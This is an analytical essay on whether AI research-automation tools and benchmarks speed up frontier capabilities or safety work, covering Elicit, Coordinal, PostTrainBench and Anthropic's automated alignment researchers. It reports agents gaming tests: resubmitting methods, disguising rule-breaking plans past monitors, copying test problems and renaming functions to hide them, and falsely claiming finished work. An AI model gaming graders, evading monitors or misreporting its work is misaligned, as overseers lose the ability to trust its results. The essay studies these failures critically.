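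An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose two necessary stages of training take 50 days each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 days to 55, but another tenfold speedup only cuts it to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they think AI will very likely help with some parts of training much more than others.

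The labs themselves are more optimistic. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that in April 2026 its Claude model Mythos Preview chose the next step in research better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that this isn't in the model's 81-page safety documentation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

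Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads the evidence differently in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He says performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat. If he is right, that is awkward for the labs, because such tasks are closer to their daily work than a test with a fixed target is. But the tasks come from only one company, and a model can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't finish their work alone.

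The labs' figures mostly measure how much AI they use and how much code it produces. Writing eight times as many lines of code could bring a much smaller gain in research, just as coding activity elsewhere grew far more than releases of finished software. The comparison of research decisions is better evidence because it tests judgement, which the agents lacked in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. But choosing well between next steps is easier than noticing on the fourth day of a project that it needs to start again.

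The labs could settle much of this by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances came from AI.

### Used inside a lab, sold, or given away

Google got a direct benefit for Gemini because it had everything the search needed: the kernel, a record of the table shapes its researchers used, the chips to test on, and the authority to put the result into the next training run. When a frontier lab can use its own tool this way, the tool affects frontier research as soon as it works, without first being sold to a customer.

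Google also sells AlphaEvolve to other companies, and Google Cloud cites the 1% saving on Gemini in its marketing. The payments company Klarna used the tool to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a far larger gain than Google's, probably because Klarna's code had more room for improvement. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to shorten its delivery routes by 10.4%. Neither result helps build more capable general models, except through the money Google earns.

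A rival lab could also buy AlphaEvolve, but Google's models propose the changes and need access to the code. Few labs would want to show their training code to a competitor.

Tools similar to AlphaEvolve are free. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that followed it. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems within months of the original paper. CodeEvolve's developers chose the comparison, and the problems are very different from a frontier model's training code. But the method is evidently easy to copy, so any one tool of this kind is easy to replace. Good problems, sound graders and the compute to run tests are much scarcer, and leading labs have more of them than anyone else.

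As with Prime Intellect's open library, the leading labs probably gain least from autoresearch. Students, academics and small companies gain more, since many of them could not previously run a hundred experiments a night. The tool could still affect the frontier if one of its users found a change that worked at large scale and published it, because every lab could then adopt it for free.

A startup that sells such a search tool would have a strong commercial incentive to sell it to the leading labs, because the tool's value to a customer depends on the customer's computing bill. A 1% saving is worth $10,000 a year to a company that spends $1 million on compute, and $190 million to one that spends the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's R&D in 2026. The founders could sell the same software to hauliers and banks instead, but they would lose the customers who could pay the most for it.

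## Research tools aimed away from the frontier: Elicit and automated safety research

Founders who want to build AI research tools without speeding up the frontier can choose a function that leading labs have little use for, such as reviewing medical papers. Or they can build a system that does most of what a lab's researchers do and point it at safety questions. Elicit took the first approach and Coordinal Research took the second. The second is harder to stick to, because anyone using the system can instead have it research how to make models more capable.

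### What Elicit does and who pays for it

Elicit searches more than 138 million academic papers, along with clinical trial records, and turns the results into reports that cite a source for each claim. It began as a project of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, and is now a company run by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun.

Suppose a toxicologist wants to know what 100 papers report about the risks of a type of cancer drug. In Elicit, a language model writes a short program in a language the company designed for such tasks. The program might screen every paper for relevance, extract the same data from each one that passes, and combine the results. Software then runs these steps as written, so every paper gets the same treatment. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller describes giving a similar task to Claude and ChatGPT.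 When he asked how many papers they had analysed, they replied that they had not done all 100. This was an informal test by a competitor, but it explains why Elicit's customers pay for a tool that applies the same steps to every paper.

Academics are Elicit's largest group of users, but its business is increasingly in medicine. According to the company's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, Elicit has agreements with about 30% of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies. The best fit so far has been health economics, where staff estimate whether a drug is worth its price and have to convince regulators and insurers. Since July 2026, customers have also been able to connect Elicit to their own AI agents. Elicit describes a research lead at a life-sciences investment firm who saves about 20 hours of initial research on each asset she evaluates.

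### Why the founders expected it to help reasoning more than AI development

*Ought's theory of change* (2022) contrasts two ways of building AI systems. Developers can train a system on final results, rewarding whatever works, or break a task into steps that people understand, and supervise each one. For example, the question "Was this a double-blind study?" breaks down into smaller ones, such as whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. A small model can answer the smaller question, and a person can check the answer.

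Ought thought that supervising the steps had two advantages. In the short run, it would make AI useful for questions such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where nobody can check the result in time to train on it. Training on results works best for tasks with quick feedback, such as getting people to click on something, and Ought wanted AI to become good at careful planning at least as fast as it became good at persuasion. In the long run, a system built from steps that people can inspect would have less opportunity to game the measure it was trained on.

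A reader asked in the comments whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Stuhlmüller replied that Elicit could have a large effect on capabilities only if it was extremely useful, in which case it would be extremely useful for safety research too. This is true, but it only means that both would speed up. If both went 20% faster, safety researchers would be no further ahead when dangerous systems arrived, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

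His other, better answer was that Ought would concentrate on helping safety researchers, and that it would be surprising if Elicit did much for capabilities compared with tools built to advance them. He also pointed out that a nonprofit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product.

Elicit is now a company with investors, and its own list of posts includes funding announcements of $9 million in 2023 and $22 million in 2025. It has moved towards drug companies for revenue, and so away from both frontier AI and AI safety. In its investor update, Elicit admits that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of powerful AI, and presents it as a step towards selling to governments and policy organisations. The hoped-for shift towards supervising steps mostly hasn't happened, because the labs went on to rely on RL, although Elicit still works that way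 on top of other companies' models.

In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, someone worried that "high-quality reasoning" is about the most general thing a product could offer and would help people plan anything. Ought answered that every tool has some use outside its main purpose, but is unlikely to do those other jobs as well as a tool made for them. This answer has held up well for the product Elicit sells.

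### Whether a leading lab would miss it

Habryka used Elicit as an example in his reply to Thibodeau in the discussion under *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*. He wrote that he didn't think Elicit was "making the world much worse". He found it hard to say whether its overall effect was good or bad, but he did not think it was bringing powerful AI much closer or making the eventual transition more abrupt.

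A rough estimate supports him. In 2022, users told Ought that Elicit saved them one to two hours a week. They had chosen to use it, so the average AI researcher would probably save less. But suppose every researcher at a leading lab would save two hours of a 40-hour week, or 5%. The labs' own products can also search for papers and summarise them. If those products would save 90% of that time, Elicit would save another 12 minutes a week, or 0.5%. That would speed up a year's research by less than two days, even if research depended only on people's time and every researcher used Elicit. If one in ten used it, the gain would be about four hours.

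Today's Elicit can do much more than the 2022 version, so the two hours may be too low. But the time it could save is limited. If reading and searching took up a tenth of a researcher's week, a tool that made them instantaneous would speed up their work overall by 11%, and they could get most of that gain from other tools without Elicit.

Elicit's advantage over those tools is also largest in medicine. The company reports that on BioASQ, a test of biomedical questions, its search found more of the relevant papers than four popular alternatives. AI researchers mostly need recent work in a field they already follow closely, and they want to try an idea rather than weigh 200 studies of it. A drug company that has to defend every claim to a regulator has much more reason to pay for a complete and traceable review.

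Elicit's methods could matter more to the labs than its product. The investor update says that models are strongest at tasks whose results are easy to check, and that Elicit tries to make other tasks easier to check. A general way of doing this would be very valuable to a lab because it would make graders easier to build. Elicit said in 2023 that it wanted to demonstrate its approach to the labs as well as to users, hoping this would lead the labs to build safer systems. Stuhlmüller noted in the podcast that Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties. He didn't claim that Anthropic got the idea from Elicit, and the resemblance also suggests that labs can develop such features without help.

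### AI tools for laboratory science

Some of Elicit's customers are biologists who use it to rank thousands of genes as possible drug targets. FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has automated more of the research process. Its Robin system searches the literature, suggests experiments and analyses the data, while people do the lab work. In 2025, this work identified ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, as a possible treatment for a common form of macular degeneration, which can cause blindness. Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spinout, sells similar tools.

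Such a system is closer to an AI research agent than a search engine is. The part that writes code to analyse cell data could also analyse the results of a training run. But leading AI labs already have good coding agents, and a laboratory tool is valuable mostly for its knowledge of biology and its connection to real experiments. Growing cells also takes days or weeks however fast the software is, so the builder of such a tool has good reason to spend money on better assays and data, which don't help AI training.

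As with Elicit, the customers help keep the product away from the frontier. A drug company will ask for better handling of patient records long before it asks for help with training a language model. This would change if the maker marketed a general "AI scientist" to AI labs, because the product would then be doing the labs' own work.

### Coordinal Research and the steps that stay the same

On Manifund, Coordinal proposed both tools for human safety researchers and systems that would do some of the research themselves. It argued that people were already using AI agents to speed up capabilities research, and that safety researchers were slower to adopt them.

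Thibodeau had often heard the objection that automated research is just capabilities work. The critics he quoted added that a founder may promise to avoid frontier capabilities, but "incentives are a powerful thing".

Comparing two projects shows how much of a research agent is specific to safety. One tries to stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong, and the other tries to make it better at maths.

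| Step | Less agreement with false claims | Better maths | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Why does the model give in? | Why does it make mistakes? | Different judgement |
| Read earlier work | Papers on honesty | Papers on reasoning | Same tools |
| Write the training code | Change the data or the reward | Change the data or the reward | Same tools |
| Run the experiment | Reserve chips, restart failed runs | Reserve chips, restart failed runs | Same tools |
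| Analyse the results | Compare scores, look for flukes | Compare scores, look for flukes | Same tools |
| Decide whether it worked | Does it stick to the truth under pressure? | Does it solve more problems? | Different measures |

An engineer who improves the four middle steps helps both projects. Those steps also take most of the engineering work, and current agents are best at them. The first and last steps differ between the projects, but a user can change them by writing a new prompt and supplying a new test.

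Some improvements are harder to transfer to frontier research. *Automating AI Safety*, a list of short projects for making coding agents better at safety experiments, takes many of its examples from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An agent with good tools for reading a model's internal activity helps an interpretability team a lot but is of little use to a team trying to speed up training. A founder who worries about the objection could build more of these tools and leave general-purpose ones to others.

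Others are likely to build that machinery anyway. By the time Coordinal wound down in 2026, some of the tooling it had developed was already standard in coding products such as Claude Code. Coordinal never had enough customers to show how revenue would have influenced its direction. But one of its last projects was to raise its system's score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. That was a sensible way to prove that the system worked, and it shows how naturally a safety research tool comes to compete on general research ability.

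### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence of what automated safety research can do comes from a leading lab's work on alignment, which means trying to make models behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time.

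The agents tried to make the models less likely to:

- agree with a user's false belief,
- comply with a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak,
- obey instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output,
- seek power,
- deceive,
- make claims that a source doesn't support,
- let someone's demographic group shape an answer,
- reveal private information,
- exploit a flawed measure of success, or
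- hide uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitoring model, which rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used the test data. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard, where the other agents could read the code and build on it.

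Three to five tests measured each failure. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the untrained model behaved well in 40% of cases and the trained one in 70%, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 50% of the gap on each of two tests scored 50%, one that closed 90% and 10% scored 30%, and one that closed 90% and nothing scored zero. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores for maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

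For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the untrained models in almost all the tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, and their search overtook the people after 6.4 hours on average. By the researchers' figures, an agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips. One person's eight hours cost $1,200.

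That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score, and a researcher who had seen those results would surely have tried something else. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure, so the agents had more chances of a lucky result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to call it a direct comparison. They interpret it as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

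The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For problems like these, with good tests and plenty of earlier research, the agents didn't seem to need an expert to tell them where to start.

The earlier research itself did help. In an experiment on agreement with false beliefs, removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap that the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was a single run, so the difference may be partly chance. If the difference is real, literature search could matter more to automated researchers than you would guess from the two hours a week it saves a person. But a lab doesn't need Elicit for literature search, since Claude agents wrote the survey.

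The researchers also ran a test closer to a lab's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for this kind of audit, while Anthropic's training had many other aims, so the result doesn't mean the two models were almost equally well aligned.

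The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, the agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. The researchers warn that a model with a stronger drive to get high scores might be much better at evading the monitors.

The results have broader limits. All ten failures already had good tests, which is why the researchers could automate the work. They did not check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a frontier model would go through. A method could also damage abilities that nobody measured, such as programming. The paper was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title is more cautious, dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized".

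### Whether automating safety research favours safety

The argument for automating safety research early is that capabilities research will continue in the meantime. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that using AI for this work should already be a priority. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that human researchers are the bottleneck, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed people on another well-specified problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks we should try extremely hard to use AI labour to get better at handling the alignment problem, and that automating alignment research is an especially important part of this.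 His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines how such automation could go wrong.

Elicit makes the related point that using early AI systems to prepare has much the same effect as slowing AI down to gain time, if those systems help with preparation much more than they add to the danger.

The reply is that the same tool speeds up both kinds of research. What matters then is the ratio. If a tool makes safety research *a* times as fast and capabilities research *b* times as fast, the amount of safety work finished before AI reaches a given level of capability changes by a factor of

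*a* / *b*.

The table gives some invented examples for a level of capability that would otherwise be 24 months away.

| Safety research | Capabilities research | Safety work done in time | Time until that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% faster | No change | 50% more | 24 months |
| 50% faster | 10% faster | 36% more | 21.8 months |
| 50% faster | 50% faster | No change | 16 months |
| 20% faster | 30% faster | 8% less | 18.5 months |

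In the third case, safety researchers get the same amount done, but legislators have eight fewer months to prepare. A tool can therefore leave the world less prepared even when it has no net effect on technical safety work.

The value of *b* is probably often close to 1, because another research system adds little to capabilities work at leading labs, which already have coding agents and tools like AlphaEvolve. If safety researchers outside the labs have been slower to automate, as Coordinal claimed, a tool that helps them catch up raises *a* without raising *b* much. By the same reasoning, a tool clearly better than anything the labs have is the most dangerous kind to build, because capabilities teams would want it too.

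Apart from its tests, monitors and instructions, hardly anything in Anthropic's system is specific to safety. Someone could reward it for raising a model's maths scores and reject methods that made the model less honest, and the agents would work in the same way. The researchers have also published their code, but this probably helps smaller developers more than leading labs, because Anthropic's capabilities teams hardly need a safety group's software for such work and other leading labs have similar tools.

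There is also reason to doubt that *a* will be large where it matters most. Capabilities research usually gives quick feedback, because a method that doesn't work produces a model that doesn't improve. The more serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

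Faster research also helps only if the results are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even without deliberate deception. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a model. If automation doubled the number of safety results but halved the share that were sound, researchers would have the same number of sound results and twice as many to sort through. The risk is less serious for a failure with a good test than for an open question, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors.

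Successful safety research can speed up AI. Companies will pay more for an agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and the lab that sells it can spend the extra revenue on research. A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* welcomed this effect as a "negative alignment tax", because it gives companies a commercial incentive to invest in alignment. This effect is also a reason to include the extra revenue when estimating *b*.

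The post, by a member of Apollo Research, argues that automated safety work needs scale. It estimates that someone could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on compute for this work in 2026 or 2027. Even the higher figure is about half a percent of OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2026. The post says investors may supply such sums faster than charities do. But investors expect a return, and the post acknowledges that a safety company can drift towards whatever sells better.

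A commenter on *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggested a partial protection: an organisation that automates alignment research without a team training frontier models "down the hall". It could work closely with independent researchers, and nobody there would have an obvious capabilities use for its tools. But an outside group would lack access to some models. The experiment with an early version of Opus 4.8 required a model that only Anthropic had, so an outside group would have to test its methods on open models and hope that they carried over.

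The most direct way to test whether a tool favours safety would be to give the same agents matched sets of safety and capabilities problems, with and without the tool, and compare the gains. Anthropic's system would suit this well, since researchers could replace the ten sets of safety tests with ten capabilities tests of similar difficulty. The agents without the tool should have the best alternative a lab would otherwise use, because a large gain over having no tool at all is weak evidence that the tool would speed up a lab's research.

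A vendor could also publish how much of its customers' computing time goes to safety projects and which features those customers request. *The case for AGI safety products* sets the useful standard that improving the product for customers should also make frontier AI safer. If most requests were for faster training runs, the tool would be drifting towards capabilities, whatever the vendor claimed on its website. The founder's claim would be much more credible if customers mostly asked for better interpretability tools and harder audits.

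Researchers could test whether the extra safety research is any good by planting errors in automated research reports and counting how many the reviewers catch. Independent teams could also apply the published fixes to new models, train those models further on ordinary tasks, and look for failures nobody had listed beforehand.

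## Test tasks for AI research that can also train models

Measuring whether a tool speeds up AI research requires a set of AI research tasks with reliable graders. A lab that obtains these tasks can also train its models on them. Tests written to warn the public about automated research may therefore help labs automate it.

### How a test becomes a training environment

Tests for AI agents and RL environments both consist of a task, a setting in which to attempt it and a grader. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agents can speed up a slow training script. She writes the instructions, sets up a machine with the script on it, and writes a program that times the new version and checks that it still works. She then tests an agent by running it on the task once and publishing the result. A lab can use the same files, unchanged, to train its model by having it try eight times and reinforcing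 the attempts that produce the fastest working scripts.

Tests and training tasks also need many of the same qualities, such as graders that are hard to cheat. A task that every model fails can't show which model is better, and it is no use for training with group scoring either.

Testing and training differ mainly in how many tasks they require. A few dozen can make a respectable test, while training takes hundreds or thousands. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that RL was the main use of its products, perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as benchmarking. This is one seller's impression, but if a company divided its engineers in those proportions, only 5% to 9% of them would be making tests.

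Test makers are also well qualified to switch to building training tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best people at this were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks, and Mechanize's founders came from Epoch AI, which builds and tracks benchmarks.

### From RE-Bench to PostTrainBench

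METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is an early test of this kind. It gives agents open-ended machine-learning research tasks and compares their results with those of human experts. METR later used it in its time-horizon measurements. Developers have also tried to raise their systems' scores on it, as Coordinal did with its safety research system.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a larger piece of a lab's work. The agent receives a small base model, which has only been pretrained, and has to make it as good as possible at one benchmark. It gets ten hours, one Nvidia H100 chip and internet access, but no training data or starter code. There are 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover maths, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice.

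In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Before this training, Gemma solved none of a sample of 20. Claude found a public dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test, and started training on about 203,000 others. After nearly six hours the training was only 38% complete, and it timed out. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, then worked out that the trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. This model solved 28.7% of a larger sample. With the remaining time, Claude trained on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The model calls cost $4.62.

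The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score),

where the official score is that of the version the model's own developer trained to follow instructions. The official versions beat the base models by 27.5 points on competition maths and by 83.5 on function calling, so a point gained in maths counts three times as much.

By August 2026, the best agents had closed most of the gap to the official versions. The later results in the table come from Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 468*.

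| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5 |
| Base models, shown a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Locus, a research scaffold | 44.7 |
| Official versions | 51.1 |

The early jump from 9.9 to 23.2 is less impressive than it looks, because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of this without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, but thought that reaching 50 or more would probably require harder methods, such as RL or learning from a stronger model. The recent scores are therefore better evidence of research skill than the early jump.

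Even a score of 51.1 wouldn't show that an agent could replace a lab's post-training team, because the agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the official version has to be good at many things, including conversation and safety. One agent's version of Gemma scored 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own, but Google's version had to do more than call functions.

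More compute also raises scores. Intology, the startup behind Locus, built an extended version of the test and scored 51.6 on it using over 4,000 hours of H100 time. That is at least 14 times the total the standard test allows for all 28 combinations. Clark guessed that an agent would pass 51.1 on the standard test before the end of 2026.

### What the public learns

Outsiders, including legislators, can't see how much of a lab's research is done by AI systems, but a public test lets them follow part of the trend without relying on the lab's own figures. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page shows that in about a year, agents went from barely improving a small model to coming within a few points of professional work.

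Some agents also broke the test's rules. Rank and colleagues had another AI agent check the code from each run for cheating, and gave flagged runs the base model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time, was flagged in 12 of 84 runs. In one, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide where they came from. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. It did so anyway after several hours and many failed attempts, probably because the rule was no longer in its working memory.

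Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking in these results. The evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 and had no violations. But the individual cases are useful warnings for anyone who plans to let agents do research unsupervised.

### What the labs get

A lab also gets all of this information, along with a target. Between March and November 2026, researchers published at least six systems designed to help agents do this kind of work, including *TrainExplorer* (2026). Locus raised Claude Opus 5's score by more than ten points. Intology, whose stated goal is to automate R&D, has also used Locus to train a model for the app-building company Bubble, and reports that the model costs 105 times less to run and makes fewer errors. So at least some of the skill seems useful outside the test.

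OpenAI made a shorter version of PostTrainBench, called PostTrainBench-Lite, and reported results on it in the safety documentation for GPT-5.6. A lab that runs such a test to check for danger also learns where its model is weak at research, and its engineers can work on those weaknesses.

A group from ByteDance and three universities has gone further and trained models on such tasks. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 tasks in the style of PostTrainBench, drawn from papers at major AI conferences and from Inspect, a platform for running AI evaluations. An automated pipeline found 547 candidates, located the data, got the graders working and discarded tasks that were unreliable or failed to separate a strong model from a weak one.

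They then gave stronger models up to five hours for each attempt at the tasks. They removed sessions that involved cheating or bad habits, or that didn't improve the model being trained, and taught two smaller models to imitate the remaining 324 sessions. The larger one, based on Alibaba's open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 in the same setup.

Much of what the model learned was basic competence. Before training, it completed at least one successful training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations; afterwards, it did so in all 28. It also learned to set up the marker that ends a model's output, a step many agents neglect. On the shorter version of the test, it still made no progress in competition maths. Gao and colleagues had discarded most of their hard maths sessions because the stronger models rarely succeeded in them either.

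So 324 good examples were enough for a small model to match a much larger one on this test, though not on AI research in general. The experiment used Alibaba's models, so it isn't evidence of how ByteDance trains its own products. But Gao and colleagues have published their code and data, which any lab can use.

A leading lab could use the same tasks for RL instead. If its model made eight five-hour attempts at each of the 281 tasks, this would take 11,240 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $34,000 plus the cost of running the agent, a trivial sum for such a lab. The time required is a bigger problem, because a hundred five-hour rounds of training would take three weeks even if all the attempts in a round ran at once. The models in these tasks are also tiny, so a lab might prefer to write tasks closer to its own work.

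### How far secrecy helps

Keeping the tasks private stops a lab from training on the exact questions, so the scores remain meaningful. It is less effective at preventing acceleration, because a lab can make similar tasks once it knows the format. Gao and colleagues produced ten times as many tasks as PostTrainBench has, mostly from published research.

Gao and colleagues also used PostTrainBench in a way that its creators may not have intended. Its website publishes records of agents' runs, which they used to find out which datasets other agents had downloaded. They then gave those datasets in advance to the agents they tested.

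Keeping test tasks private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a private test for broken graders, which are common. An evaluator who runs private tasks on a lab's model over the internet has to send them through the lab's servers and trust the lab not to keep them.

A compromise would be to publish the scores, a general description and a few sample tasks, and give the rest only to independent researchers who agree not to share it. The public would still get most of the warning, but a lab would have to write its own grader. That would be a small obstacle for a leading lab and a larger one for trailing labs and startups, which have fewer people who can write research tasks.

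Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their work is dual use, and plan to release harder versions as agents improve. Harder versions keep the test informative but also give developers new targets. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether governments and labs treat the scores as a warning and act on them, because otherwise the test only speeds up AI research.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

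Unlike an academic group, which can publish a test without selling it, a company that makes tests has to find customers, and the customers with the most money want training environments.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research addresses this problem in *The case for AGI safety products*, where AGI means AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running projects that would take an expert six months. He published it when Apollo was changing from a charitable project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo now sells tools for monitoring coding agents, so he has an interest in the conclusion, and he says he worries about his own motivated reasoning.

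He thinks a safety company is a good idea only if what customers pay for also reduces extreme risks. For that to happen, work on today's systems has to remain useful for much more capable ones, which he expects because he thinks they will be scaled-up versions of current systems. Ordinary customers' problems must also overlap with the dangerous ones. For example, a bank might buy a monitor to stop an agent from leaking client data. If the vendor can adapt that monitor to catch an agent secretly working against its developer, the bank's money and feedback help with both problems.

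Hobbhahn considers such companies "an actively bad idea" if either kind of transfer fails, because the need for revenue will draw people away from more useful work. For this reason, he thinks most theoretical research and most governance work should stay in nonprofits. Monitoring seems the most promising product to him, though he notes that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

He calls the main danger "getting pulled sideways" and gives three examples:

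- A company sells safety evaluations to labs, which then ask for capability evaluations and RL environments, and these are more profitable.
- A company's safety monitors turn out to be good for analysing what models can do, and it moves its staff to that.
- The labs are too small a market, so the company builds products for ordinary businesses that have no clear connection to the original risk.

Elicit's move into health economics resembles the third kind of drift, which wastes a safety organisation's talent but doesn't accelerate AI. The first kind does accelerate AI, and it takes very little new work because the company already has the tasks and graders.

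Hobbhahn points out that there is always an argument for the profitable choice. For example, adding capability environments might help a company grow and so increase its safety budget. A commenter on his post argued in earnest that founders should build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more capital and a larger team. This could work if the company sells accounting software in the meantime. But if it sells training environments to leading labs, it has to do enough good later to make up for the acceleration, and by then its investors and employees will expect it to keep selling them.

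His main safeguard is founders who care about the risks, because he thinks a purely commercial company would drift sooner. That may be true, but the founders' motives can weaken as new people join. He also suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration before a team decides whether to become a company or a charity. This seems more useful, since the team could learn what customers want before it depended on their money.

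### Whether safety companies usually drift

Some critics think safeguards like these hardly ever work. In one LessWrong discussion, a critic wrote that safety companies almost inevitably make things worse, and that any new one should have to meet a very high standard. A founder of such a company replied that he didn't know of enough examples to call this a pattern, though he accepted Anthropic as the strongest one.

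The founder is right about the numbers. If someone judged that three of five comparable companies had drifted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The sample would also be biased, because a safety company that became a leading lab is much better known than one that sold a modest monitoring tool and stuck to it. Hobbhahn names several companies that he thinks are still doing useful safety work, including Goodfire, which builds tools for understanding what happens inside models, and Gray Swan, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. But these companies are young, and their commercial temptations will grow if they succeed.

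However, the critic's argument doesn't depend on a reliable percentage. There is a plausible reason to expect safety companies to drift toward capabilities work, since people with the same skills earn more there. Commercial pressure also changes companies with no safety mission, as it did when Cursor went from editing code to training models. The harm done in the worst case matters too. If nine safety companies stay small and useful and the tenth becomes a leading lab, the tenth will probably affect the pace of AI more than the other nine affect safety.

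The founder also argued from an estimate that capabilities work gets about 250 times as much funding as safety work. He thinks people in a field as small as safety should look for projects that could do a lot of good and worry less about avoiding harm. Taken literally, the estimate justifies a very large risk of drift. A startup that spends its budget on safety raises total safety spending by about 250 times the percentage by which the same budget would raise capabilities spending. Even if nine out of ten startups with equal budgets drifted into capabilities work, the percentage increase in safety spending would still be about 28 times the increase in capabilities spending.

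This calculation is weak because it treats a safety company that drifts into capabilities work as an average recipient of capabilities funding. A company that spent years learning how to measure AI research would be selling labs a skill they find hard to hire. The argument works much better for a company whose expertise has little value for training models, such as one that insures businesses against accidents with AI agents.

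### Environments that train honesty

Some founders hope to avoid the conflict by selling labs environments that make models safer. Many focus on honesty because current models often claim to have finished work that they haven't.

Suppose a model tries to fix the leap-year bug eight times. It succeeds twice, reports that it is stuck three times, and submits a broken fix while claiming success three times. An ordinary grader gives the two working fixes 1 and everything else 0. The average is 0.25, so the honest reports and the false claims all get an advantage of −0.25, and training discourages them equally.

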